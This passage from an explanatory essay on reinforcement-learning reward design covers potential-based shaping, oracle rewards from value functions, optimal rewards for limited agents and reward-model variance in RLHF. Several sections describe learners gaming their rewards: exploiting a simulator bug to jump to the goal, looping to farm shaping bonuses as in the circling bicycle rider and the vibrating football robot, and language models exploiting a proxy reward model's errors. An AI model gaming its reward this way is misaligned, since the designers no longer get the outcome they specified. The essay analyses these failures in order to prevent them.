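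The designer then sets a budget B, the maximum number of states besides the goal that may have a reward, and looks for the most informative reward within it. Any policy that is best under this reward must also be best under the original one. Raising B never lowers the best available score, because every reward allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. The budget formalises the trade-off between informative and sparse rewards. A potential-based reward built from the true value function gets the maximum score, but usually has to give a reward in most states.

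Checking every set of states would take too long, so Devidze and colleagues' algorithm adds one state at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most. They tested it on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand for five important cells, favouring the room entrances. It gave +1 for the best action in each of those cells and −1 for any other, and the learner ended up with a suboptimal policy. When the algorithm chose the rewards for the same five cells, this did not happen. When it could also choose the cells, three cells were enough to do about as well.

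In a second task, the learner had to pick up a key and carry it along a line to a goal. It failed to learn with the original reward, which came only at the end. The researchers then divided the task into 40 states and allowed rewards in five of them as well as at the goal, and the learner succeeded. One of the highest rewards was for picking up the key, a subgoal a human designer would probably have chosen too.

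These results suggest that a few well-placed rewards can provide most of the benefit of a fully dense reward. But Devidze and colleagues assume a teacher who already knows the best policy and the value of every action, and the linear program also starts from a known target policy. Both methods show that good dense rewards exist, but not that a designer could find one for an unsolved task. The argument about speed is strongest where the designer has reliable partial knowledge, as with the key.

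### Leaving less room for surprises

The safety argument is that rewarding progress makes a learner less likely to find an unintended solution. A forum writer who posts as porby imagines training a two-legged robot in simulation, either by rewarding it only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres away or by scoring every step of the climb, down to the placing of its toes. If training under the first reward somehow succeeded, the robot might walk, but it might also exploit an error in the simulated physics to launch itself across the world. Detailed rewards for each step would make the launch much less likely.

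Suppose a bug in the corridor simulator lets the learner jump from cell 3 straight to the goal. With the sparse reward and γ = 0.99, jumping is worth 0.97 from the start and walking is worth 0.91, so a learner that finds the bug will use it. If each ordinary move to the right also earns a bonus of 0.1, walking is worth 1.87 and jumping only 1.27, because a learner that jumps misses most of the bonuses.

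In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby makes the point more generally. Each reward constrains what the learner can do without scoring worse, so more rewards leave fewer goals compatible with good performance in training. A learner with a sparse reward also has to discover its own intermediate aims to earn anything, and some of those aims may be undesirable. Training a model to predict text is the extreme case of a dense reward, because every output is compared with the right answer.

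This argument has two important limits, which porby acknowledges. Dense feedback constrains behaviour much less in situations unlike those in training, so a system could in principle score well at every step of training and still behave badly elsewhere. There is also very little experimental evidence on whether dense rewards produce safer systems. In the post, porby gives reasons to expect that they do and asks for tests.

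Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the exchange about the robot. porby had argued that an unguided search would almost never find a distant reward, so any search that works must have a lot of structure, which makes its results easier to anticipate. Byrnes replied that a search can have enough structure to work and still find solutions its programmers never imagined. His example was MuZero, a program that learned to play chess and other games. Nobody could read its source code and predict its chess strategies, except that they would tend to win. He added that nobody could have predicted from the design of the human brain that people would invent nuclear weapons.

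porby largely agreed, but said that the important question is how much room the search has. MuZero may find surprising chess moves, but it is safe to assume that it will not start pursuing some goal outside chess. That seems right, although it has little to do with dense rewards. MuZero's rewards in chess come from winning, and what confines the program is the closed world of the game. A system that acts on the open internet would not have that protection, and a dense reward would have to do much more of the work.

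The two sides also disagree about whether surprises are bad. The freedom that let AlphaGo Zero discover good moves would also let the robot exploit the physics. A dense reward makes both outcomes less likely, so its appeal depends on whether the designers can already describe an acceptable solution.

### When progress pays more than success

A dense reward can also create unintended solutions. Take the bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right, with no charge for moves to the left. Walking straight to the goal earns ten bonuses and the final reward of 1, for a total of

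0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ ≈ 1.87

But the learner could instead step right, then left, and repeat this for ever. It collects a bonus on every other move:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

Under the best policy for this reward, the learner walks to cell 9 and then steps back and forth between cells 8 and 9, which is worth 5.41. It never reaches the goal, because the bonus that made the jump unattractive also made the goal unattractive.

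In this example, planning further ahead makes the learner behave worse. A learner that considers only the next reward always moves right and reaches the goal. One that plans three moves ahead turns back at cell 9, because stepping back, returning and then entering the goal earns 1.18, compared with 1.10 for entering at once. It faces the same choice each time it returns to cell 9, so it never enters the goal.

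Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered this kind of loop early on. Their simulated rider had to keep a bicycle upright and steer it to a distant target. They added a seemingly reasonable reward to guide the rider to the target, but the rider circled instead, repeatedly collecting the reward. Half of each circle brought the bicycle closer to the target, so rewarding approach without penalising retreat gave the rider more reward on every lap.

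The hand-written reward for the four rooms may have failed in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.95, a learner that repeatedly left a rewarded cell by the best action and then stepped back into it would collect about 10.3 in total if every move went as intended, which is more than the 10 it would get for reaching the goal.

One response is to make the bonus smaller. The table shows what each strategy is worth from cell 0 for three sizes of bonus.

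| Bonus for each move right | Walk to the goal | Jump from cell 3 | Step back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 1.27 | 5.03 |

Walking is the best policy only if the bonus is between about 0.009 and 0.02. A smaller bonus doesn't prevent the jump, and a larger one makes it worth turning back at cell 9. Even at 0.02, the last decision is almost a tie, since entering the goal from cell 9 is worth 1.0200 and stepping back first is worth 1.0195. That gap was about 0.02 under the sparse reward, so, judged by the action gap, the bonus has made the final step harder to learn. The upper limit also depends on the discount, and falls to about 0.002 with γ = 0.999, which a much longer task might need.

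Designers can remove the loop without relying on such a narrow range. The fully dense reward from the linear program kept every intermediate reward negative, so that no other state could be more attractive than the goal. In the corridor, the designers could give a reward of −0.1 for each move to the left and zero for each move to the right. Stepping back and forth would then reduce the agent's total reward, and the action gap in cell 9 would rise from 0.02 to 0.12. The potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues is a more general solution.

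However, neither fix would stop the agent from jumping. With the penalty for moving left, walking and jumping each earn what they did under the sparse reward, so jumping is still better. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy whether or not it is wanted. A designer who adds dense rewards to speed up learning can keep the original goal, but one who adds them for safety has to change which policy is best, which requires knowing which solutions to rule out.

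## The case for an ideal reward built from the value function

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a football robot with the same fault as the circling bicycle rider. It gets a bonus for reaching the ball, so it vibrates against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. An obvious fix is to take the bonus back whenever the robot loses the ball.

Potential-based shaping applies this repair everywhere. It gives each state a score Φ, called its *potential*. The learner gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with lower potential. If the potential is the true value of each state, the result is an oracle reward.

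### Why the bonuses cancel

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return discounts later rewards, so the additions are worth

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens with every later state except the last. After T moves, all that remains is

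γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the episode never ends, γ^T shrinks to nothing. Either way the additions are worth −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the learner started and not on anything it did. For every policy, the values with shaping (V′ and Q′) are therefore

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The result of Ng and colleagues therefore holds for near-optimal policies as well as the best one.

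The bonus of 0.1 for each move right, which made the corridor learner shuttle back and forth for ever, becomes safe in this form. If cell k has a potential of 0.1k and the goal has a potential of 0, the learner earns 0.091 for moving right from cell 8 and loses 0.108 for moving back from cell 9. After discounting, it loses about 0.016 on each lap between the two cells.

Q and V fall by the same amount, so their difference, the advantage, does not change, and shaping cannot widen the action gap. Moving right from cell 0 is still only 0.009 better than moving left, but a good potential makes that difference visible in the next reward.

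### What the guarantee requires

The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. Suppose the designers give every cell in the corridor a potential of −2, including the goal. With γ = 0.99, each move then earns an extra 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. This bonus is the same in both directions, but it makes wandering for ever worth 2, while walking straight to the goal is worth only 1.10. If the goal has a potential of 0 instead, the final move earns an extra 2, and walking straight to the goal is better again.

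Tasks with a time limit need a similar correction. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that when a task has a fixed number of steps, the reward at the last step must subtract the potential of the final state. Otherwise a learner that ran out of time in cell 9 would keep its credit for getting that far. If γ = 1, the proof also requires every policy to finish eventually, because discounting does not shrink the leftover potential of a learner that never finishes.

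Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can break the guarantee when the return is still discounted. Suppose each cell's potential is its number, and the goal's is 0. A learner that enters the goal from cell 9 gets a reward of 1 and a shaping term of −9, for a total of −8. With the correct formula, never finishing is worth −9, so entering is better. Without the discount in the formula, stepping between cells 9 and 8 forever is worth about −0.5, so the learner does better by never entering the goal.

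Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other kind of addition is safe in every environment. Suppose there is no discounting, and two routes between the same pair of states earn different total bonuses. In a task where the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better, the bonuses would make the worse route score higher. To be safe everywhere, an addition must therefore give every route between two states the same total. Let Φ(s) be the total bonus for getting from a fixed starting state to s. The bonus for a single move from s to s′ is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

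The converse allows exceptions in particular tasks. Ng and colleagues write that other additions may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". The penalty of 0.1 for each move left is not potential-based, but it is harmless in the corridor because moving left is always a mistake there. In a task with a prize of 1 one move to the left and a prize of 0.95 one move to the right, the penalty would make the smaller prize the better choice. The course notes *Inverse RL* likewise explain that the result assumes the environment's transitions could be anything.

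### Using the true value as the potential

Now let the potential be V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. The expected reward for taking action a in state s becomes

expected value of [r + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = A\*(s, a)

The first term is Q\*, so on average a best action receives a reward of 0 and any other action receives a negative reward equal in size to the long-run return lost by choosing it.

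In the corridor with γ = 0.99, cells 4, 5 and 6 have values of 0.9510, 0.9606 and 0.9703. The rewards for the two moves from cell 5 are

- right: 0.99 × 0.9703 − 0.9606 = 0;
- left: 0.99 × 0.9510 − 0.9606 ≈ −0.019.

Every move right earns 0. This includes the last one, because the reward of 1 for reaching the goal offsets cell 9's potential of 1. Wrong moves earn between −0.009 in cell 0 and −0.020 in cell 9. If these numbers are too small to be convenient, the designers can multiply all the rewards by 100 without changing the ranking of policies.

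A learner that considers only the next reward now acts perfectly, because the best policy's value is V\*(s) − V\*(s) = 0 in every state and the learner can ignore later rewards. Parr shows the benefit using *value iteration*, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from those of its neighbours, usually starting from 0. With the sparse reward, information about the goal spreads one cell per pass and takes ten passes to reach cell 0, whereas with V\* as the potential, the initial guess of 0 is already correct everywhere.

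When outcomes depend partly on chance, the reward for a single move equals A\* only on average. A learner on a slippery floor might choose the best action, slide the wrong way and get a negative reward. It would still have to try each action several times to learn whether a negative reward came from a bad action or from chance.

### Why counting mistakes is not enough

A designer might try to simplify the oracle reward by giving 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. Knox classifies this reward as misaligned in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. His example is a grid where the agent should reach the goal in the shortest average time, with no discounting. A policy that makes no mistakes is still best, but the return now measures the number of mistakes, regardless of how much time each one wastes.

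In the corridor, walking into the end wall in cell 0 wastes one move, while stepping back from any other cell wastes two, one to go back and one to return. A learner that hits the wall three times therefore wastes three moves, one fewer than a learner that steps back twice.

| Behaviour, starting from cell 0 | Moves to reach the goal | Total with −1 per mistake | Total with A\* as the reward (γ = 0.99) |
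|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits the wall three times | 13 | −3 | −0.027 |
| Steps back twice | 14 | −2 | −0.036 |

Counting mistakes ranks the slowest learner second, whereas the advantage ranks the learners correctly. The error is small here because each mistake adds a similar number of moves. If one cell had a trapdoor that led to a detour of 100 moves, a single fall would still score −1 and rank above two steps back. A learner that stopped improving before it reached the best policy could then end up with one that takes the trapdoor.

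Knox's reward has a clearer signal, since every mistake lowers the reward by a full point. It passes the weaker test of correctness and may well be easy to learn from. But it is not an oracle reward, because it does not show how good each action was.

### Any policy's advantage will do

The cancellation works for any potential, so the designer does not have to use the value function of the best policy. Jia and colleagues prove this for process rewards. Take any policy μ, however poor, and reward each step with its advantage A^μ(s, a) under that policy. The expected total reward for a policy π is then

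J(π) − J(μ)

where J is the expected total under the true reward. Since J(μ) is the same whichever policy is being judged, A^μ ranks all policies correctly. This is the shaping result again, with the value function of μ as the potential.

Researchers often reward language models with estimates of Q^μ instead, for example the chance that a reference model will reach the right answer after a given step. Without subtracting V^μ(s), this rewards the learner at every step for the full value of its new position rather than for the change from its old one.

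Jia and colleagues give a two-step example where this goes wrong. The learner first chooses between rooms b and c, which earns no reward. It can then earn 1 or 0 in room b, or 2/3 or 1/2 in room c. The best plan is to go to b and take the 1. The reference policy μ always takes the worse option in each room, so the value of b under μ is 0 and the value of c is 1/2. The table shows the total reward for taking the better option in each room.

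| Route | True reward | Q^μ as the reward | A^μ as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room b, then the better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Room c, then the better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q^μ as the reward, the learner chooses c and loses 1/3. Using the advantage instead avoids this because the learner has already received 1/2 for entering c and gets only the 1/6 improvement for its second step.

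However, the advantage function A^μ of a poor policy μ is not an oracle reward. At the first step, it gives 1/2 for going to c and 0 for going to b, so a learner that considers only the next reward still wrongly chooses c. A learner has to look two steps ahead to see that b is better.

### Where an error does harm

A mistake in the potential makes learning harder but leaves the reward correct. Suppose the designers of the corridor use V\* as the potential but set its value for cell 5 too high by 0.5. Moving left from cell 6 now earns 0.476 instead of losing 0.019. A learner that considers only the next reward will move left, lose 0.5 by stepping back to cell 6, and repeat this forever. But after discounting, each lap loses 0.019, the same as the detour loses in the original task, so a learner that maximises its whole return will still walk to the goal.

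In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as leaving the reward unchanged and starting the learner's Q estimates at the potential. This helps explain why a bad potential does limited damage, since it amounts to a bad first guess that experience can correct. The result also narrows the disagreement between supporters of outcome rewards and supporters of progress rewards. Sutton and Barto advised designers to put their knowledge into the initial value function, and for these algorithms potential-based shaping does the same thing.

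A mistake in the step rewards themselves can be much worse. Suppose the designers estimate A\* directly and give a reward of 0.001 for moving left in cell 0, when the true figure is −0.009. This error of 0.01 changes the best policy, because the learner can now collect a total of 0.1 by walking into the wall for ever, whereas going to the goal earns 0.

Jia and colleagues put a limit on this kind of damage. If the estimated advantages have a mean squared error of ε, the learner loses at most

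2H√(Cε)

plus any loss from imperfect optimisation. H is the number of steps, and C is a coverage coefficient for the data on which the estimates are accurate. With ten steps, a C of 20 and a typical error of 0.01, the limit is 0.89 in a task where the total reward is at most 1. That is close to no guarantee, although the actual loss could be far smaller.

A designer who is unsure what progress looks like should use their best guess as a potential. Knox asks what would happen to a reward for moving towards the goal if someone moved the goal, or if the designer misunderstood which moves lead there. The agent would then learn the wrong route from direct step rewards. The same misunderstanding in a potential would slow learning, but the right route would remain best.

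It isn't clear how many designers follow this advice. Parr writes that everybody changed how they do shaping after the paper by Ng and colleagues, but Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) say in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that potential-based shaping is rarely used in practice. Knox's survey of autonomous driving papers supports them. He and his co-authors analysed eight papers with shaped rewards in full, and none used a recognised safe method. Knox adds that people often overlook the assumptions behind potential-based shaping, including that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. Part of the case for fitting the reward to the learner is that some learners don't satisfy these assumptions.

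### How much data a rough value function saves

Gupta and colleagues calculate how much an approximate V\* can speed up exploration. They assume that the designer has an estimate Ṽ that is accurate to within a known factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

If β is 1.5, the true value lies between the estimate and 1.5 times the estimate. Gupta and colleagues use the estimate to modify an algorithm that explores optimistically, rather than adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The algorithm gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries it more often. Their version scales these bonuses according to Ṽ, so the learner spends less time exploring states with low estimated value. It also caps the learner's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

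Ṽ caps the value of an action's consequences, so the learner soon stops trying any action whose cap is below the value of the best action. It can then ignore every state reachable only through such actions. In a maze where the learner starts in the middle and the goal is on the right, a good estimate can rule out the whole left half.

The theorem limits the learner's total shortfall, meaning the return it loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term is

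H · β · Ṽ_max · √(N · T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the largest estimated value, and N is the number of state-action pairs that the estimate cannot rule out. The average shortfall per episode is this figure divided by T. To bring the average down to a chosen level, the learner therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to N. Ruling out half the maze roughly halves the data needed, according to this term.

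The bound also replaces a factor of H² in the standard result with H · β · Ṽ_max. In a task with 100 steps and a single reward of 1 at the end, β · Ṽ_max is at most β, so if β is 1.5, one factor of H falls from 100 to at most 1.5. But much of this gain comes from knowing that the total reward cannot exceed 1, which requires no knowledge of how to do the task.

The estimate rules out more states when mistakes lose more value. With β = 1.5 and no immediate reward, it is certain to rule out an action only if the action loses more than a third of the state's value. In the discounted corridor, a wrong move loses at most about 2%, so β would have to be below about 1.02 to guarantee that the learner could reject a step back at once. A rough value function is therefore more useful for avoiding large dead ends than for choosing between similar moves.

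Gupta and colleagues' simulations fit this pattern. They covered an open grid, a corridor where the learner started at one end, and a double corridor where it started in the middle. With β set to 1.5 and 1.9, the algorithm with both the cap and the scaled bonuses generally learned fastest, and the cap usually helped more than the bonuses. The benefit was greater in the double corridor, where half the cells were irrelevant, than in the single one. In the corridors, raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning.

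These tests favoured the method because each estimate was the true V\* multiplied by a random factor, chosen separately for each state. A person's guesses are more likely to be wrong in a consistent way, for instance by overrating every cell in a dead end near the goal.

### The problem of circularity

One objection is that the ideal reward is circular, because building it requires knowing V\*. Anyone who knows V\* and how the environment responds to each action can already choose the best action by looking one step ahead, without training a learner.

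The reply is that a rough V\* can be much cheaper than an exact one. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where each step cost 1 and moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. They estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, on the assumption that each attempted move makes about 0.8 steps of progress. This took no training. In a harder version, the learner had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They estimated the total number of steps, t, and treated the five stages as equally long. A learner that had completed n stages had a potential of

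−t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the learner is, on average, halfway through its current stage. Both estimates leave out much detail, but Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

Parr suggests an even simpler potential for balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the original reward is only a penalty for crashing. The potential is the negative of the pole's angle from upright. The learner soon learns that tipping over is bad, without waiting for a crash.

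Designers can also avoid the circularity by starting with the value function of the current policy and improving the policy in rounds. By the formula for J(π) − J(μ), a policy that never takes an action with a negative A^μ does at least as well as μ. In the two-room example, μ earns 0. A learner that always takes the action with the highest A^μ goes to room c and earns 2/3. Under this new policy, room b is worth 1 and room c is worth 2/3, so the learner chooses b in the next round, which is the best plan. Each round needs only the values of a policy that the designers already have.

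This approach stalls if the current policy almost never succeeds, as when it moves randomly in the resetting corridor. The designers would probably estimate the policy's value as 0 in every state, so every advantage would be 0 too.

A crude potential would still help there. Give cell k a potential of 0.1k and the goal a potential of 0, as before. Each correct move now earns between 0.09 and 0.10, while a wrong move earns 0 in cell 0 and a negative reward everywhere else. A learner that considers only the next reward would go straight to the goal, even though this potential is far from V\*. In cell 0, for example, the potential is 0 and the true value is 0.91. The designer only needs to know which moves lead toward the goal, which is obvious in a corridor but much harder to judge for a half-finished mathematical proof.

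## The case that the best reward depends on the learner

When a learner in a corridor gets a bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right, it walks straight to the goal if it considers only the next reward, but never gets there if it plans three moves ahead. The task, the reward and the designers' aim are the same in both cases, so whether the bonus is good or bad depends on the learner.

Some researchers think that, in general, the best reward depends on the learner. Even when a reward correctly captures the goal, how easy it is to optimise depends on the particular learner. On this view, designers should ask which reward will make their own learner do best.

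### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) formalise this question in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. They study agents that simulate possible futures before each move and favour the action with the highest estimated return. These agents rarely have enough time or memory to simulate everything that matters.

The designers have an *objective reward*, which expresses what they want, but they don't have to give the agent the same one. The *optimal reward problem* is to find

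R\* = the reward R that maximises the expected objective return when this agent plans with R in this environment

The objective reward is one of the candidates, so an optimal reward never does worse than it by the designers' measure. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.1 solves the problem for the learner that considers only the next reward, because no policy reaches the goal in fewer than ten moves. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also distinguishes a designer with a goal from the agent that has to learn, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does.

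Potential-based shaping limits designers to rewards that rank policies as the objective reward does, but a limited agent may still follow different policies under two such rewards. In the corridor, an agent that plans three moves ahead starts out moving at random under the sparse reward but walks straight to the goal with V\* as the potential. Both rewards have the same best policy, but the agent doesn't always find it. A bad potential can do harm for the same reason, as when the short-sighted learner shuttled between cells 5 and 6.

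Sorg and colleagues prove that shaping is equivalent to an older method from computer chess. A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after H moves and adds a score L for the position it has reached. This score is called a *leaf evaluation*, after the end points of the search tree. If the designers instead use L as a potential, the bonuses add up to the discounted leaf evaluation plus a constant that is the same for every future from the current state, so both methods lead the planners in the paper to the same choices.

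Neither method can favour one of two equally long routes with the same start and end states, but an unrestricted reward can, by penalising a move along the way. Suppose an agent can reach a cell by two routes of two moves each, and the second move of one route passes a pit, with a 10% chance of sliding in. The agent judges each move from two simulated outcomes. In 0.9² = 81% of cases, neither simulation includes the slide, so the routes look equally good, even with a potential, which adds the same amount to both. A small penalty for the move past the pit would steer the agent to the safer route.

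### Experiments in a maze with pits

Sorg and colleagues tested agents in mazes of 25 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. Eight of the cells were pits, and an agent that fell into one went back to the start. The objective reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

While the agent acted, an algorithm adjusted either an unrestricted reward or a leaf evaluation to increase the objective reward the agent collected. For comparison, other agents used V\* as the leaf evaluation, or values they learned from experience.

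The first agent used *Sparse Sampling*, which simulates a fixed number of outcomes for each action, here two. Moves failed 20% of the time and took the agent to one side. The researchers tested planning depths from one to four moves and averaged the results over 100 trials. Agents with tuned rewards beat those with leaf evaluations and came close to optimal behaviour at each depth.

With V\* as the leaf evaluation, planning one move ahead worked better than planning three. The two routes past the pit suggest why. An agent that looks one move ahead compares the two middle cells, and V\* is lower for the one beside the pit. An agent that looks two moves ahead finds the same V\* at the end of both routes, so it has to detect the pit from its own simulations. Deeper planning also gives the agent more opportunities to choose an action whose value it has overestimated by chance.

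The second agent used UCT, a planning method that simulates whole sequences of moves and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Its early simulations include many poor moves, which distort its estimates. To isolate this problem, the researchers used mazes in which moves never failed. They ran 50 trials, and the agent simulated 100 sequences before each decision, at depths of up to 15 moves. Tuned rewards again led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth, while leaf evaluations helped less as the depth increased. At a depth of five, a tuned leaf evaluation did better than V\*, the true value function, so V\* is not always the best potential for a limited agent.

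The advantage of unrestricted rewards depends on how the agent is limited. If it evaluates every possibility exactly but only to a fixed depth, V\* fully compensates for what lies beyond that depth, and no other reward can do better. The comparison with tuned leaf evaluations may also overstate the advantage. In the Sparse Sampling experiment, the tuned leaf evaluations did worse than those learned from experience, so the tuning had evidently not found the best ones.

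Finding a good reward also took tens of thousands of steps in a very small maze. The tuning algorithm treats the numbers in the reward as parameters of the agent's policy, so designing the reward is in effect another way of training the agent.

The best reward for a learner can also change during training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a reward that the designer recomputes after each update. In one example, the learner starts out equally likely to choose each action. The first reward is low for the worst action and high for all the others, so the learner drops the worst one. The next reward is low for the two worst actions, and so on. The early rewards don't identify the best action, but the sequence leads the learner towards it. A designer who knew the best action could have rewarded it immediately, so the example shows only that a changing reward can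 work.

### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* finds a similar dependence in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a *reward model* to predict which output people prefer, and a language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The paper assumes that the preferences reflect a ground-truth reward and distinguishes two properties of a reward model.

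*Accuracy* is the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the ground truth. *Reward variance* measures how much the scores differ among outputs that the language model is likely to produce for a given prompt:

Var = E[(r(y) − r̄)²]

Here y is an output sampled from the language model, and r̄ is the average reward of such outputs. Changing the gaps between rewards without changing their order can change the variance but not the accuracy.

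Take a pass-or-fail reward and a model that succeeds with probability p. The average reward is p, so a success differs from it by 1 − p and a failure by p. The variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a pass/fail reward is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so a model has as little to learn from a task it almost always fails as from one it has nearly mastered.

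Variance matters because *policy gradient* methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, make outputs more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. If all the likely outputs have similar scores, training changes very little. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

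The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the outputs and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. The proof also has to rule out training that starts slowly and then speeds up, which it does by showing that when the variance is low, the quantities that could make the gradient grow quickly are small too.

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. For a pass-or-fail reward, lowering the success rate from 50% to 1% multiplies it by about three. These effects are mild, but actual training can take much longer than the minimum. If all puzzles of each kind were equally hard, the minimum time for the video model in the first section would be only about twice as long on FlowFree as on mazes, yet the model hardly improved on FlowFree.

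*MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. This supports choosing prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which can speed up training without changing the reward.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* then compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that is almost completely wrong. The accurate one ranks every output correctly but gives them all nearly the same reward, between 0 and 1/T. The inaccurate one gives 1 to a single good output and tiny rewards to all the others, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the right order, the ones that include the good output, so the inaccurate model's accuracy is no more than 0.2%.

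Training with the accurate model takes time at least proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. With the inaccurate model, the time is at most inversely proportional to the good output's initial probability. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output.

The obvious fix of multiplying the accurate model's rewards by a large number did not change the results in preliminary tests. In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples, so larger rewards also amplify the noise.

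At almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others, so the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is a fault. Developers can also skip the training, sample several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method, because only the order of the scores matters.

The best reward also depends on the starting policy. Suppose a task has two good outputs, and each of two rewards gives credit for a different one. A language model that often produces the first output and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a model that favours the second output as strongly, even if both models start out equally good.

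### How long a proxy beat the ground truth

The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train language models of about 1 to 3 billion. ArmoRM, a published reward model, replaced human judges as the ground truth. The researchers trained five imperfect reward models, or *proxies*, on different mixtures of its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by dividing the ground-truth rewards by 1,000 on half the prompts. The table compares these rewards for the main language model, Pythia-2.8B.

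| Reward | Variance at the start | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained proxies | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the shrunken reward raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Training with one proxy raised it more than training with the ground truth did, but only for the first couple of the six epochs. The training software counted each pass through the prompts as two epochs. With longer training on a proxy, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than it did with the ground truth, and could fall as the trained model exploited the proxy's errors.

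After one epoch, the correlation with improvement in ground-truth reward was 0.83 for a reward's variance and 0.94 for a measure that combined variance with accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers designed to have low variance. In similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation for variance alone was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance matters, but it is not a reliable measure of a reward model's quality by itself.

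The researchers also used four public reward models to train several language models. The table shows how much the ground-truth reward rose for three of them.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

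RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for training Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for the other version of Llama. Its lead on Llama-3.2-1B disappeared with a different policy gradient algorithm. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three language models and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was the least accurate and never produced the largest gain in ground-truth reward.

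*ReDit* (2025) uses the theorems about variance to argue for adding random noise to pass-or-fail rewards, and reports faster training and better performance. However, the noise leaves each output's average reward unchanged, so it would make no difference with the exact gradients that the theorems assume. If the method works, it must be because of how algorithms learn from small samples.

### When partial credit gets in the way

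Even a completely accurate reward with plenty of variance can lead a learner to settle for mediocre outputs. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how this happens. Each output has an adjustable score that determines its probability. In the simplest case, policy gradient training raises that score at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

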